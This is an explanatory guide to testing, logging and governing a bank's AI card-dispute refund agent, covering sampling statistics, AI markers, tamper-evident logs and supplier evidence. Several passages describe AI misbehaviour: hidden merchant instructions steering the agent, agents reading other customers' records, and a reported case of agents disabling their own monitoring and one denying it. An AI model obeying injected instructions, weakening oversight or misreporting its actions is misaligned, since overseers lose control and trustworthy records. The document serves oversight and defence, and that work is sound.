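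Repeating a test does not help if the agent lacks the necessary skill. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests multi-stage analytical tasks, 11 of 13 agents failed at least one of three attempts on every task of one type. In the banking test, the best model completed only about 40% of tasks even when Shi and colleagues gave it the right documents, so finding the rules was only part of the difficulty.

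Single-run scores are improving quickly. On Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark*, which draws on the same research, Qwen3.8 Max led with 51.3% at the start of December 2026, about twice the best result from March. That score does not measure whether an agent succeeds repeatedly. Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, and that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. In their customer-service test, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

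None of these scores predicts the refund agent's error rate, because the researchers chose difficult tasks and did not include the imaginary bank's payment limit or evidence check. But a bank that sees such gaps between the results of one run and many should run each of its own test disputes more than once.

### A limited launch

Test disputes never fully match real ones, so the bank should expose the agent to customers gradually. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a firm could require minimum levels of consistency and safety before it moves an agent from a pilot into full use. The bank should write these levels down before the pilot starts, because the card department will find it easier to argue for lower ones once it knows the result.

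| Stage | Disputes a month | Agent's limit | How the bank checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | 20,000 | It pays nothing | Staff decide every dispute without seeing the agent's answer |
| Pilot | 1,000, chosen at random | $50 | A tester rereads every decision |
| Extension | 10,000, chosen at random | $100, then $200 | A tester rereads a sample |
| Full use | 20,000 | $200 | A tester rereads a sample |

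In the shadow stage, testers can concentrate on the disputes where the agent and staff disagree. If the agent is wrong on 1% of disputes, staff are wrong on 2%, and they never make the same mistake, they will disagree on 600 disputes. At six minutes each, a tester can reread these in 60 hours. Some of the errors will be the staff's. If the agent and staff do make the same mistake, testers who reread only the disagreements will miss it.

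In the pilot, the agent could pay out at most $50,000 a month. Rereading all 1,000 decisions would take about 100 hours. The bank has to choose the disputes at random, since an agent that gets only short letters about small purchases will look better than it is.

Even in a random pilot, a month without fraud at a $50 refund limit is weak evidence about a $200 limit, because fraudsters have less reason to attack an agent that pays less. The bank should therefore raise the limit in steps and examine the refunds just below each new limit.

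### What a clean sample proves

Once the agent is in full use, testers can reread only some of its decisions. Suppose a tester draws 300 of the month's 20,000 disputes at random and finds no wrong refund. If the agent wrongly refunds a share *p* of disputes, a random dispute has no wrong refund with probability 1 − *p*, and a sample of *n* disputes has none with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The tester can then ask which error rate would produce a clean sample only 5% of the time:

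(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For *n* = 300, *p* is about 1%, or 200 disputes a month. This is the 95% upper limit. If the error rate were any higher, the chance of drawing a sample with no errors would have been less than 5%. The true number of wrong refunds could be zero, but it could also be 150 a month.

Solving the same equation for *n* gives *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*). To show that the rate is below 0.1%, or 20 disputes a month, the tester needs about 2,995 clean cases. At six minutes each, that takes about 300 hours instead of 30. For small error rates, the upper limit is approximately 3 ÷ *n*.

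The calculation assumes that every dispute has the same chance of selection, so the tester should draw from the complete log rather than from a list the card department prepared. A sample taken on one Tuesday could miss a fault that lasted from Wednesday to Friday.

The 1% upper limit also depends on the tester recognising every wrong refund in the sample. If the tester notices only five in eight, as the bank's reviewers do, the limit rises to 1.6%, or nearly 320 disputes a month.

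The result applies to another month only if the agent and the disputes stay much the same. The tester would need ten months to collect 2,995 cases at 300 a month, and the supplier may well change the model before then.

Requiring a sample with no errors can also fail an agent that is within the bank's limit. With its runtime check, the refund agent wrongly pays about 0.5% of disputes, half the 1% that the bank permits, but it would have a 78% chance of failing a test that allowed no errors in 300 cases. A test with a larger sample can allow some errors and be just as strict. Each test below would pass an agent with a 1% error rate at most 5% of the time.

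| Sample | Wrong refunds allowed | Hours of work | Chance of passing an agent with a 0.5% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 30 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 100 | 44% |
| 3,000 | 20 | 300 | 92% |

If an agent fails the smallest test, the tester must not draw another 300 cases and report the better result. With twelve samples of 300, an agent with a 1% error rate has about a 45% chance of producing at least one with no errors.

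The bank can check its absolute limits without sampling, because software can go through all 15,000 refunds in a month and list any that exceeded $200 without approval. Testers should spend their time on decisions that need judgement, such as whether the customer really made the purchase.

### Looking for rare and costly errors

A random sample contains few unusual disputes. Suppose 400 disputes a month come from customers who have already filed several that month, and the agent wrongly pays 10% of them, at close to $200 each. These 40 wrong refunds would cost nearly $8,000 a month. But a random sample of 300 would include only about six such disputes, and there is a 53% chance that the agent wrongly paid none of the six.

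The tester can instead divide disputes into groups by risk and sample more heavily from the dangerous ones:

| Group | Disputes a month | Sample | Wrong refunds found | Estimated monthly total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers with several disputes | 400 | 100 | 10 | 40 |
| Everyone else | 19,600 | 250 | 2 | 157 |
| **All** | **20,000** | **350** | **12** | **197** |

The tester has to multiply each group's error rate by the group's size before adding the results. Dividing 12 errors by 350 cases would give 3.4%, or nearly 690 wrong refunds a month, more than three times the proper estimate.

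Cost to the bank should not be the only reason to sample a group. In the earlier example, the agent wrongly refused 20 of the 2,000 disputes from customers with poor English. A random sample of 300 disputes would contain about 30 from these customers and have a 74% chance of including none of the wrong refusals. If the tester drew all 300 from this group, that chance would fall to about 5%.

The bank has to define the groups by facts it knows before it sees the agent's decision, such as the customer's history or the size of the charge. Because the groups reflect what the bank already worries about, it also needs the sample from everyone else, which may reveal a problem nobody had thought of.

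### Testing again after a change

After a material change, such as a new model version, the testers cannot add new results to the old sample, because the two sets of results come from different agents. They should repeat the tests that the change could affect and compare the two versions on the same disputes.

Suppose both versions handle the same 1,000 disputes and reach different decisions on 16. The testers read those 16 and find that the new version was wrong on 12 and the old one on four. If the versions were equally good, the new one would do at least this badly only about 4% of the time. The new version is therefore probably worse, although the difference is less than one percentage point and testers would probably miss it if they compared two separate samples of 300.

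This comparison does not reveal errors that both versions make, so the testers also need disputes with known answers. Szpruch and colleagues recommend turning every incident and near miss into a permanent test for all agents that share the affected capability. For example, if a merchant's hidden instruction once made the refund agent refuse a valid claim, that message should be in every later test. The testers should also add new cases each time, because the builders may adjust the agent until it passes the old ones without fixing the underlying weakness.

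An agent's behaviour can also change without an obvious error. Szpruch and colleagues use the term "orchestration drift" for a gradual change in the steps an agent takes. If the refund agent used to check a customer's earlier purchases in 60% of disputes and now does so in 20%, the testers should investigate even if they found no errors in the latest sample.

### When another AI model marks the tests

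Rereading 3,000 disputes takes 300 hours, so banks have a strong reason to let a second AI model check the agent's work. That model could review all 20,000 of the agent's monthly decisions, but it will also make mistakes.

Two numbers describe those mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of wrong decisions that the marker flags as wrong, and specificity is the share of correct decisions that it accepts. If *p* is the true error rate, the marker flags a share *q* of all decisions:

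*q* = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

The first part consists of real errors and the second of false alarms. Solving for *p* gives the correction:

*p* = (*q* + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula in this way, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for tests that AI models mark. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978.

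Suppose that after a model change, a marker with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 flags 4% of the refund agent's decisions. The corrected error rate is 0.02 ÷ 0.88, or about 2.3%. Of the 800 flagged decisions, about 409 are wrong and 391 are false alarms. The marker also misses about 45 wrong decisions, so the true number of wrong decisions is about 455.

When errors are rare, a small change in specificity has a large effect on the corrected rate. If specificity were 0.97 instead of 0.98, the corrected rate would fall from 2.3% to 1.1%. At 0.96 it would be zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to only slightly more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

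The bank can measure both numbers only by comparing the marker's judgements with people's. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs (a sensitivity of 87%) and 91 of the 94 dissimilar pairs (a specificity of 97%). With only 94 dissimilar pairs, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from about 91% to 99%. That range would make the refund agent's corrected error rate almost useless.

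To measure a specificity of 98% to within half a percentage point, people would have to mark about 3,000 correct decisions. The bank would need roughly as many to show a rate below 0.1% without an AI marker. The bank saves work only if it can reuse the measurement for several months, which requires the marker's error rates to stay the same.

How often people agree with an AI marker can also depend on whether it passed or flagged a message. Li and colleagues used two AI models to check whether simulated customers had kept to the facts of their tasks. When people reread 120 of the messages, they confirmed most of the markers' passes but far fewer of their flags. A bank that counted every flag from such a marker as an error would overstate the number of errors.

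Errors that the agent and the marker share are more dangerous because the marker does not flag them. Szpruch and colleagues argue that AI markers judge whether an answer sounds plausible, so they tend to accept the fluent mistakes they are supposed to catch. Szpruch and colleagues consider such markers unsuitable as the main control where an error would have serious consequences.

The correction does not solve this problem. Suppose the bank measured the 90% sensitivity on mistakes made by staff, but the marker detects only half of the refund agent's mistakes. With a true error rate of 2.3%, the marker would flag about 3.1% of decisions, and the formula would give a corrected rate of 1.2%. The bank would report about half the true rate and believe that it had allowed for the marker's mistakes.

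The bank should therefore measure how well the marker detects the agent's own errors, and preferably use a marker model from another supplier, though different suppliers' models may still share some weaknesses. Where a fixed rule is enough, as when comparing a refund with the original charge, software should apply it.

An AI marker is most useful for finding cases that people should read. In the example, a tester who read the 800 flagged decisions would find about 409 errors in 80 hours, while 800 randomly chosen decisions would contain about 18. As with the evidence check, people should also read a random sample of the decisions the marker accepted.

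### Letting AI do the second line's review

Some proposals would have AI do much more than mark tests. Deloitte's *Automating Agentic AI Governance for Banks* recommends second-line "Risk Agents" that would make most judgements about other agents' risks, before and after controls are applied, and pass exceptional cases to people. Each Risk Agent would read a detailed, structured record of the use case and apply the bank's method for one type of risk. Software would then block any agent from launching without the necessary approval.

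The main argument for using a Risk Agent is the volume of reviews. If a bank had 10,000 agents and each needed 40 hours of review a year, the second line would need more than 200 full-time reviewers. Deloitte, a consultancy that advises banks on such projects, warns that manual review would become the main obstacle to using agents on that scale. An overworked reviewer who approves ten agents a day may also be less careful than a good Risk Agent.

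Automated review could also happen more often. A Risk Agent could reassess the refund agent within minutes whenever its record changed, while a person might do so once a year.

The main objection is that the Risk Agents may not be independent of the agents whose work they judge. A bank would not let the same analyst design an agent and approve it, but it could easily do something similar with AI. In Deloitte's design, one set of agents helps owners write the record, another proposes controls, and the Risk Agents judge the result. If they all run on the same model, a misunderstanding in the record could pass through every stage. For example, if the model assumes that a $200 limit per payment also limits the total per dispute, it may write that error into the record, propose no further control and then approve the agent.

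A Risk Agent that overlooks split payments could also approve hundreds of faulty agents in an afternoon, while a human reviewer who makes the same mistake will approve a few before a colleague notices. Owners may also learn which wording in the record leads to a low rating and use it even when it is inaccurate.

Deloitte's proposal keeps people responsible for very high-risk uses and for the Risk Agents' decisions. Deloitte also concedes part of the objection by keeping independent assurance manual "for now". Banks may not be ready for much more automation. Lipsky (2026), in *Agentic risk management could arrive ‘sooner than we think’*, reported in September that the models were capable but that banks lacked the platform and governance to run agentic systems safely.

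The volume argument is strong for agents that search policies or summarise meetings, and much weaker for the few that can move money. A bank could let AI review the first group. For the second, AI could prepare the evidence and people could decide whether each agent may launch.

People can test a Risk Agent with the same methods they use for the refund agent. They could slip in records with known faults to see how many it catches, and reread a random sample of 300 of its approvals. If all 300 were sound, the bank could be fairly confident that no more than about 1% of the agent's approvals were wrong. At that rate, 10,000 approvals could still include 100 unsafe agents.

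### The decision

The testers' findings should lead to one of four decisions. The results below are examples for the refund agent.

| Decision | Example of a result | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | No more than 20 wrong refunds in 3,000 cases, and every absolute limit held | The agent handles all disputes up to $200 |
| Approve with conditions | The agent passed, but the suspension drill took 12 minutes instead of five | The agent starts, and the card department has 30 days to fix the switch |
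| Restrict | The agent passed on letters in English but failed on letters in other languages | Staff settle the disputes that arrive in other languages |
| Refuse | The agent followed hidden instructions and read other customers' records | The agent does not start |

A condition needs a deadline and a consequence. If the card department does not fix the suspension switch within 30 days, the approval should lapse automatically. Otherwise the department has little reason to hurry, and the switch may still be slow a year later.

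Restricting an agent often makes more sense than rejecting it. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. If the refund agent performed like this, the bank could limit it to preparing cases for staff.

A high average score should never offset a breach of an absolute limit. Suppose the agent settles 99.8% of test disputes correctly but reads another customer's records in two of 500 hostile tests. Attackers can repeat any attack that works, so those two cases matter more than the average. The bank should refuse to launch the agent until its builders have restricted the lookup tool, and the testers should then repeat the hostile tests with new letters.

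## Records and supplier documents as evidence

After the launch, risk officers, auditors and examiners will rarely watch the refund agent settle a dispute, so they have to judge the agent from records of what it did and from its supplier's documents. ComplexDiscovery, a publication about electronic evidence, asks whether an agent's logs can "establish what actually happened" when its conduct matters in a lawsuit, an investigation or an audit. Many logs can't, because engineers designed them to find software faults.

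### What makes a record usable

A record is usable as evidence if it is complete, was made at the time of the event, is hard to alter, can be traced to a particular agent and a responsible person, and contains enough to reconstruct the decision. A record that lacks even one of these qualities can be of little use.

The payment system records refunds promptly in a list that is hard to alter, but the list omits refusals, so an auditor who relied on it alone would never learn of a valid claim that the agent turned down. A note that a manager writes in June about a refund she approved in March is also weak evidence, because by June she may know that the refund was wrong.

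An approval is traceable only if the record names the person who gave it. The OCC states in a footnote that AI helped prepare its framework for examiners and that "a human" reviewed, edited and approved the content. That is enough for a public document, but a bank that recorded approvals of large refunds this way could not find out who had approved them.

Reconstruction is the hardest quality to achieve. Suppose the agent refuses a claim at 10 a.m. because the case file contains a delivery receipt, and the merchant withdraws the receipt at noon. A tester who opens the file the next day will think the agent ignored the evidence, so the record has to preserve what the agent could see at 10 a.m.

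Akka's *How do you reconstruct what an agent knew when it decided?* recommends recording every change to the agent's state in a journal as it happens. The bank can then replay the journal up to the moment of the decision. With only a log of the agent's outputs, the bank would have to guess what the agent knew. Akka sells software for this purpose and calls the reconstruction exact, which is true only if the journal includes everything the agent read. Replaying the journal does not explain why the model chose one answer over another. Running the model again may give a different answer, so the record must include the original one.

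Good records also help the bank repair damage. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), SAFR, the Singapore design for runtime checks, covers records that support remediation as well as review. If a model version was faulty for two days, a bank that records the version used for each dispute can list the roughly 1,330 disputes that version handled and correct them. Without that field, the bank would have to reread the whole month's disputes.

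### The record of one $180 refund

A customer paid $180 for a coffee grinder that never arrived. The record of the refund could look like this:

| Field | Entry | Where the entry comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Dispute 48213, "goods not received", $180 | Dispute queue |
| Agent | The refund agent's own identifier | Login system |
| Data read | The customer's letter, the merchant's reply and the card charge, each with a fingerprint of its contents | Gateway between the agent and the bank's data |
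| Proposed action | Refund $180 to the card that paid | Checkpoint |
| Rule applied | Unapproved refunds on a dispute total no more than $200; earlier refunds on this one: $0 | Checkpoint |
| Result | Allowed; $180 paid, with the payment's reference number | Checkpoint and payment system |
| Versions | The exact versions of the model, the agent's instructions and the rules | Supplier's response for the model; the bank's change register for the rest |
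| Reviewer | None required, because the total is below $200 | Checkpoint |
| Responsible person | The head of card disputes, by name | Inventory |
| Time | Request 09:14:07, proposal 09:14:31, approval 09:14:32, payment 09:14:33 | Each system's clock |

The "$0" in the rule field is easy to leave out, but without it a tester could not tell whether this was the only refund on the dispute or the second $180 refund on a $360 claim.

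The reviewer field should never be blank, because a blank could mean either that nobody had to review the refund or that the reviewer's name was lost. The clocks also have to agree. If the checkpoint's clock runs three seconds fast, the record can show the payment leaving before anyone approved it, and an auditor may spend a day investigating a breach that never happened.

The bank can record the agent's explanation of its decision in another field, provided it labels the explanation as the agent's own. FINOS's *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, part of an open framework for financial firms, recommends recording reasoning processes, actions and decision factors in enough detail for an investigation after an incident. The explanation may help an investigator decide where to look, but the investigator has to establish what happened from the other fields.

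### Whether a control existed and whether it worked

Firms often answer a question about whether a control worked with evidence that it existed. For the $200 limit in March, the bank might offer any of these:

| Evidence | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| The refund policy | Someone decided that there should be a limit |
| A screenshot of the limit's setting on 1 March | The limit was set on that day |
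| A rejected test refund on 15 March | The limit worked once on that day |
| A rejected test refund on each of 31 days | The limit worked at one moment every day |
| A complete list of March refunds and approvals | No unapproved excess left the bank, whether or not the limit worked |

Suppose a software update disabled the limit for three days. A test on one random day of the quarter would have about a one in thirty chance of detecting the fault, while a daily test would detect it within a day. The test could be a proposed refund of $201 to an account the bank owns, so that the bank would lose no money if the refund went through.

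The complete list shows only whether a breach occurred. If the agent proposed nothing above $200 during those three days, the list would contain no breach even though the bank had no working limit. The bank would have met the control objective by luck, and it should still report that the limit failed, because the agent may propose $900 the next time.

A month without any rejected refunds is just as ambiguous. Either the agent never proposed a refund above the limit or the limit was not working, and only a test can distinguish the two.

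### How a hash-linked log reveals alteration

An append-only log accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. The bank can link the entries with a hash function to reveal whether anyone has broken that rule. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, and with a good one, nobody can feasibly alter or replace the text without changing its fingerprint.

Software calculates each new fingerprint from the new entry and the fingerprint before it. If *r*ₙ is entry number *n* and *H* is the hash function, the fingerprint is:

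*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ)

A toy formula is enough to see the effect. Start from zero, multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the amount of the refund and keep the last three digits. Now suppose someone later changes the first refund from $180 to $80:

| Entry | Refund | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $180, changed to $80 | 180 | 80 |
| 2 | $60 | 320 | 620 |
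| 3 | $140 | 380 | 480 |

The change alters every later fingerprint, so an auditor who kept the original final fingerprint, 380, will notice it without rereading the entries. An increase of exactly $1,000 would go undetected with this toy formula. Real hash functions such as SHA-256 cover the whole entry, which makes undetected changes much harder.

The auditor needs that separate copy because someone who controls the entire log can change an entry and then recalculate all the fingerprints after it, which makes the chain consistent again. The bank should send the latest fingerprint at fixed times to people who do not run the log, such as internal audit. If it does so every midnight, someone could still change a morning entry unnoticed that afternoon, but not the next day. Deleting the most recent entries leaves a shorter but valid chain, so the auditor also needs the copy to detect deletions.

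A hash-linked log cannot reveal an event that nobody logged. Suppose the checkpoint's log contains 15,000 refunds for March and every fingerprint matches, but the payment system made 15,012. The twelve missing refunds bypassed the checkpoint, so checking the fingerprints would not detect them. A false entry would also pass, because the fingerprints only show whether an entry has changed since it was logged.

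The bank can find the twelve refunds by comparing the agent's log with the payment system's list. It needs other checks for events that move no money. Every dispute that enters the queue should end in a refund, a refusal or a transfer to staff, and every lookup in the agent's log should match one in the database's access log.

### How long to keep the records

US consumer rules generally require a bank to keep evidence for two years showing how it handled a card dispute. *Control 2.6*, the catalogue entry for agents built with Microsoft's software, recommends keeping test results and change logs for seven years. It bases this on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on company accounts, but the seven-year rule under that law covers outside auditors' papers. The bank should therefore not cite that rule as a reason to keep its own test results for seven years, though it may have other good reasons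 to do so.

Software can also delete records too early. According to *Control 2.6*, the Microsoft product that keeps transcripts for 28 days keeps its other analytics data for at most 180 days, about a quarter of two years.

However, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a firm to keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires. Customers can ask the firm to delete their data, unless the firm must keep it by law or needs it for a legal claim. Storage is cheap, so the main drawback of keeping everything is the damage if someone steals it. At 20,000 disputes a month, a theft could expose 480,000 disputes if the firm keeps records for two years and 1.68 million if it keeps them for seven.

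The EU AI Act gives banks another reason to keep records. According to ComplexDiscovery, the Act's right to an explanation became applicable on 2 August 2026. The right covers decisions based on high-risk uses, such as credit scoring. A bank that has deleted the record of a decision will struggle to explain it.

The bank can reduce the conflict by splitting the record. It could keep the customer's letter for two years and keep the amount, rule, result and versions for longer, without the customer's name. It must suspend deletion for any dispute that leads to a lawsuit.

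Splitting does not solve the problem for a hash-linked log, because deleting a letter from it would break the chain. One solution is to encrypt each customer's data with a separate key before it enters the log. When the retention period ends, the bank destroys the key. Nobody can then read the letter, but every hash still matches. This works only if no copy of the key survives in a backup.

Fingerprints can give away personal data. A card number usually has 16 digits, and receipts or records often contain the first six and the last four. Because the final digit is calculated from the others, this leaves only about 100,000 possible numbers. A computer can calculate all their fingerprints in less than a second and find the one that matches. The bank should include a secret key when it calculates the fingerprint of any short piece of data.

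A bank achieves little by deleting a letter after two years if the model's supplier keeps a copy. Morrison Foerster reports that the OCC's privacy considerations include retention, deletion and vendors' use of data, and that a bank may revisit them when the model, provider, data or purpose changes.

### Why an agent's own account is weak evidence

Some firms let the agent write the record. VirtusLab, a software consultancy, describes programming agents that produce an audit record along with their code, including what they were asked to do, the tools they used and the alternatives they considered. This is convenient, and for code it does limited harm, since a reviewer can run the program to see whether it works. A reviewer can't test a refund this way. If the agent writes "I checked the merchant's reply" but never opened it, the reviewer can't tell from the record that the statement is false.

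A language model produces an explanation of its decision in the same way as any other text, and the explanation can be plausible without accurately describing what led to the decision. The agent may also misreport its actions. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two recent cases in which its agents had weakened safety monitoring after taking routine instructions as permission. One of the agents then falsely denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

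OpenAI suggested that the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation for it. The reason matters little for a bank's records, because an investigator who had relied on the agent's answer would have concluded that the monitoring was still in place.

Many current models also write out their reasoning before they act, and people can read it for signs of trouble. This reasoning is more useful than an explanation given afterwards, but Brodsky (2026) reported in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

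AI agents appear to be getting harder to monitor. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests new models before their release. Its December 2026 paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), reports that many of the properties that help people catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which other monitoring methods cannot yet fully replace.

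The bank should therefore keep any visible reasoning it can get from the agent, but none of its controls should depend on that reasoning being honest or complete. The logs the bank relies on must come from systems the agent does not control. In the record of the $180 refund, the facts come from the queue, the gateway, the checkpoint and the payment system. The agent's account should have no permission to edit, pause or delete their logs.

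An alarm should also go off if a log stops receiving entries. If 20,000 disputes a month arrived at random around the clock, the chance of none arriving in a given 20 minutes would be about one in 10,000. In practice, fewer disputes arrive at night, so the alarm would need a longer delay then.

People need similar limits. *Control 2.6* describes a read-only role that lets validators inspect an agent's results but not change the agent. However, the agent's owner grants the role, so an owner with something to hide could delay it. The bank should give validators this access when the agent launches, before any dispute arises.

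### What supplier documents show

The bank's own logs end where the supplier's systems begin. Because MAS holds firms accountable for third-party AI, as CNA reported, a bank in Singapore has to gather what evidence it can about the supplier's model. Most of that evidence comes in four forms:

| Source | What the bank can learn | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| System card | How the developer tested a particular model and what weaknesses it found | How the model behaves with the bank's instructions, tools and customers |
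| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An outside body found that the supplier has a system for managing AI | Whether any particular model is accurate |
| SOC 2 report | An independent accountant's opinion on the supplier's controls over security and sometimes other subjects | Whether the model gives good answers |
| Contract rights | What the supplier must disclose, permit or leave unchanged | Whether the supplier does so |

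A system card is a document in which an AI developer describes a model's abilities, weaknesses and test results. The bank should take into account that the developer chose the tests and wrote the card. It should also read the figures with its own attackers in mind. If hidden instructions succeeded in only 1% of the developer's tests, a fraudster who sent 100 letters would still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming each attempt had an independent 1% chance.

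An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers only the activities in its stated scope. A supplier could be certified for its consulting business but not for the service that runs the refund agent's model. The bank should ask for the certificate's scope and date.

A type 1 SOC 2 report covers the design of a supplier's controls on a single date, while a type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. The bank should generally ask for type 2 and check the period, the exceptions the accountant found and any subcontractors the report leaves out. If the period ended in September, the report doesn't cover a change made in November.

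The accountant also works from samples. If all 25 of the supplier's software changes in a sample had proper approval, the 95% upper limit on the share of changes without approval would still be about 11%. The accountant's report normally lists controls that customers have to operate themselves, such as cancelling the digital keys of staff who leave. The supplier's controls depend on these, so a bank that skips the list may leave a gap.

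Contract rights, such as the right to inspect a supplier's records, give an examiner evidence only when the bank has used them. DORA requires contracts for critical or important functions to include rights of access, inspection and audit. More detailed EU rules let banks use certificates and suppliers' audit reports for these functions, but banks may not rely on them alone over time. Banks that share a supplier can pool their audits, which saves each bank money and spares the supplier repeated identical visits.

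Small banks may struggle to get such rights. The OCC (2025) asked community banks about their difficulties with contract negotiations, due diligence and oversight when dealing with their main service providers. In September 2026, the OCC (2026) proposed new guidance on third-party risk, so US expectations may change. A bank that cannot get an audit right can still lower the refund limit or choose another supplier.

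None of these sources covers the bank's own use. Even if a supplier has an excellent system card, a current certificate, a clean SOC 2 report and a generous contract, the refund agent could read the wrong customer's records because of a mistake in the bank's lookup tool.

### Changes that nobody announced

The version field in the refund's record is the supplier's own account of which model answered. The supplier might change the model without changing its name, or alter a safety filter or default setting without calling it a new version. *Control 2.6* advises firms to subscribe to the supplier's announcements, but the supplier chooses which changes to announce.

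The bank can look for hidden changes by giving the agent the same 200 test disputes every night. Some decisions will vary even without a change. Suppose the agent departs from its usual decision on an average of 1% of the disputes (two cases) on an ordinary night, and 4% (eight cases) after a hidden change. An alarm set at six or more differences would sound falsely about one night in sixty and catch the change on the first night about 81% of the time. An alarm set at three or more would catch nearly every such change, but it would sound falsely about one night in three, and staff would soon ignore it.

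The nightly disputes must resemble real ones and run through the same connection. Otherwise the supplier could update the service that customers use while the test still reached the old version. The disputes must also vary, because if all 200 are about missing parcels, the bank will not notice that the new version misreads hotel bookings.

The bank can also test, for example, how the agent performs when the supplier's service is slow or unavailable. It cannot test whether the supplier keeps customers' letters or uses them to train new models, so for that it relies on the contract and on whatever an outside auditor has checked.

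### Dependence on a few providers

A second supplier protects the bank only if the two fail independently. If each supplier's service is down 0.5% of the time, or about 3.6 hours a month, and the failures are independent, both will be down at once for about a minute a month. But if both rent computers from the same cloud company, one fault there could stop both for hours. The bank therefore needs to know who its suppliers' suppliers are, and its contracts can require suppliers to disclose this.

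In November 2025, EU authorities designated 19 technology suppliers as critical under DORA, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The designation allows the authorities to oversee these suppliers directly. This oversight gives a bank some comfort about the infrastructure it shares with other banks, but it does not prepare the bank for an outage.

The bank must also test the agent separately with the second supplier's model, because a signed contract with that supplier shows only that the bank has somewhere else to send disputes. The best evidence that the fallback works is a drill in which the bank sends a small share of real disputes to the second model and a tester reviews the results.

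### An assurance case for the $200 limit

An assurance case sets out a claim, the evidence for it and the argument that connects them. Engineers use such cases for nuclear plants and aircraft. A bank can use one to combine its records, tests and supplier documents in a form that someone else can check.

The claim "the agent does not pay more than $200 without approval" has no dates, and the limit could apply to each payment or to each dispute. A testable version is that, from 1 to 31 March, the agent's refunds on any one dispute added up to no more than $200 unless a member of staff had approved the excess before payment.

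The claim is true if the agent can pay only through the payment system, the limit counts correctly, the limit was on all month, and the approvals were real.

| Part of the argument | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can pay only through the payment system | The list of its permissions; failed attempts to pay by other routes | A forgotten key to an older payment tool |
| The limit adds up all refunds on a dispute | The specification; a rejected second refund of $180 | Totals that update only overnight |
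| The limit was on throughout March | 31 rejected test refunds; the log of changes to the limit | A fault that began and ended between two daily tests |
| Staff really approved every excess | Reviewers' logins, decisions and the files they opened | A reviewer's password that several people share |

Supplier documents hardly matter here, because the payment system, not the model, enforces the limit. They would matter much more for the claim that the agent understands letters in Spanish.

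All four parts have to be true, and any of them could be wrong. If, for example, the bank were 95% confident in each part and the parts were independent, it could be only about 81% confident in all four. A long chain of fairly good evidence can therefore be weaker than it looks.

Separate evidence helps more than another step in the same argument. For example, software can check the complete list of March refunds for any that exceeded the limit without approval. But if the list comes from the same payment system that the argument relies on, one error there could make both unreliable. To guard against this, the bank can compare the refund amounts with the card network's settlement records, which neither the bank nor the agent writes. The list covers only March, so the four-part argument is still the reason to expect the same result in April.

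An assurance case can also be true without covering the risk it is meant to address. Suppose a customer files a $360 purchase as two disputes of $180 each, and the agent pays both. Each dispute is within the limit, so the claim is true and all the evidence is sound, but the customer has received $360 for one purchase and nobody approved it. To prevent this, the bank would have to count refunds by card charge as well as by dispute, and reword the claim to match.

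People who write an assurance case tend to look for evidence that supports it. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. A public review found that widespread belief that the aircraft was safe anyway had undermined its safety case. At the bank, a tester who did not write the case should try to disprove it on a copy of the payment system. The tester should start with the right-hand column of the table, then look for ways to get the money out that the case does not cover.

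## What the board and internal audit need

The imaginary bank's directors meet a few times a year and will not read an assurance case for every limit on every agent. They have to make the few decisions that nobody below them can properly make, and they need a short report that shows whether those decisions are working. Internal audit has to tell them whether they can believe the report.

### What directors decide

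The board should decide how much loss and error to accept, which uses to prohibit, which executive is accountable for the agents, and which events must cause the bank to stop an agent without waiting for a meeting. It can leave the rest to management.

| The board decides | Management decides |
|---|---|
| Wrong refunds may affect at most 1% of disputes and cost at most $42,000 a quarter after recoveries | The limit per dispute, the hourly cap and which cases go to staff |
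| No agent may close a customer's account without a person's approval | Which permitted uses to build first |
| The head of retail banking answers to the board for every agent in that business | Who reviews cases and who is on duty |
| Payments stop whenever the refund limit fails | How to stop them, and who settles disputes in the meantime |

In a quarter with 60,000 disputes, 1% is 600 wrong refunds. The bank fails to recover about $70 of each, which gives the $42,000.

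Directors should not set the $200 limit themselves. They would have to meet whenever the card department wanted to change it, and they would later be judging the results of their own choice. They should decide which uses to prohibit, however, because the business case for a new use usually includes the bank's savings but leaves out harm to customers.

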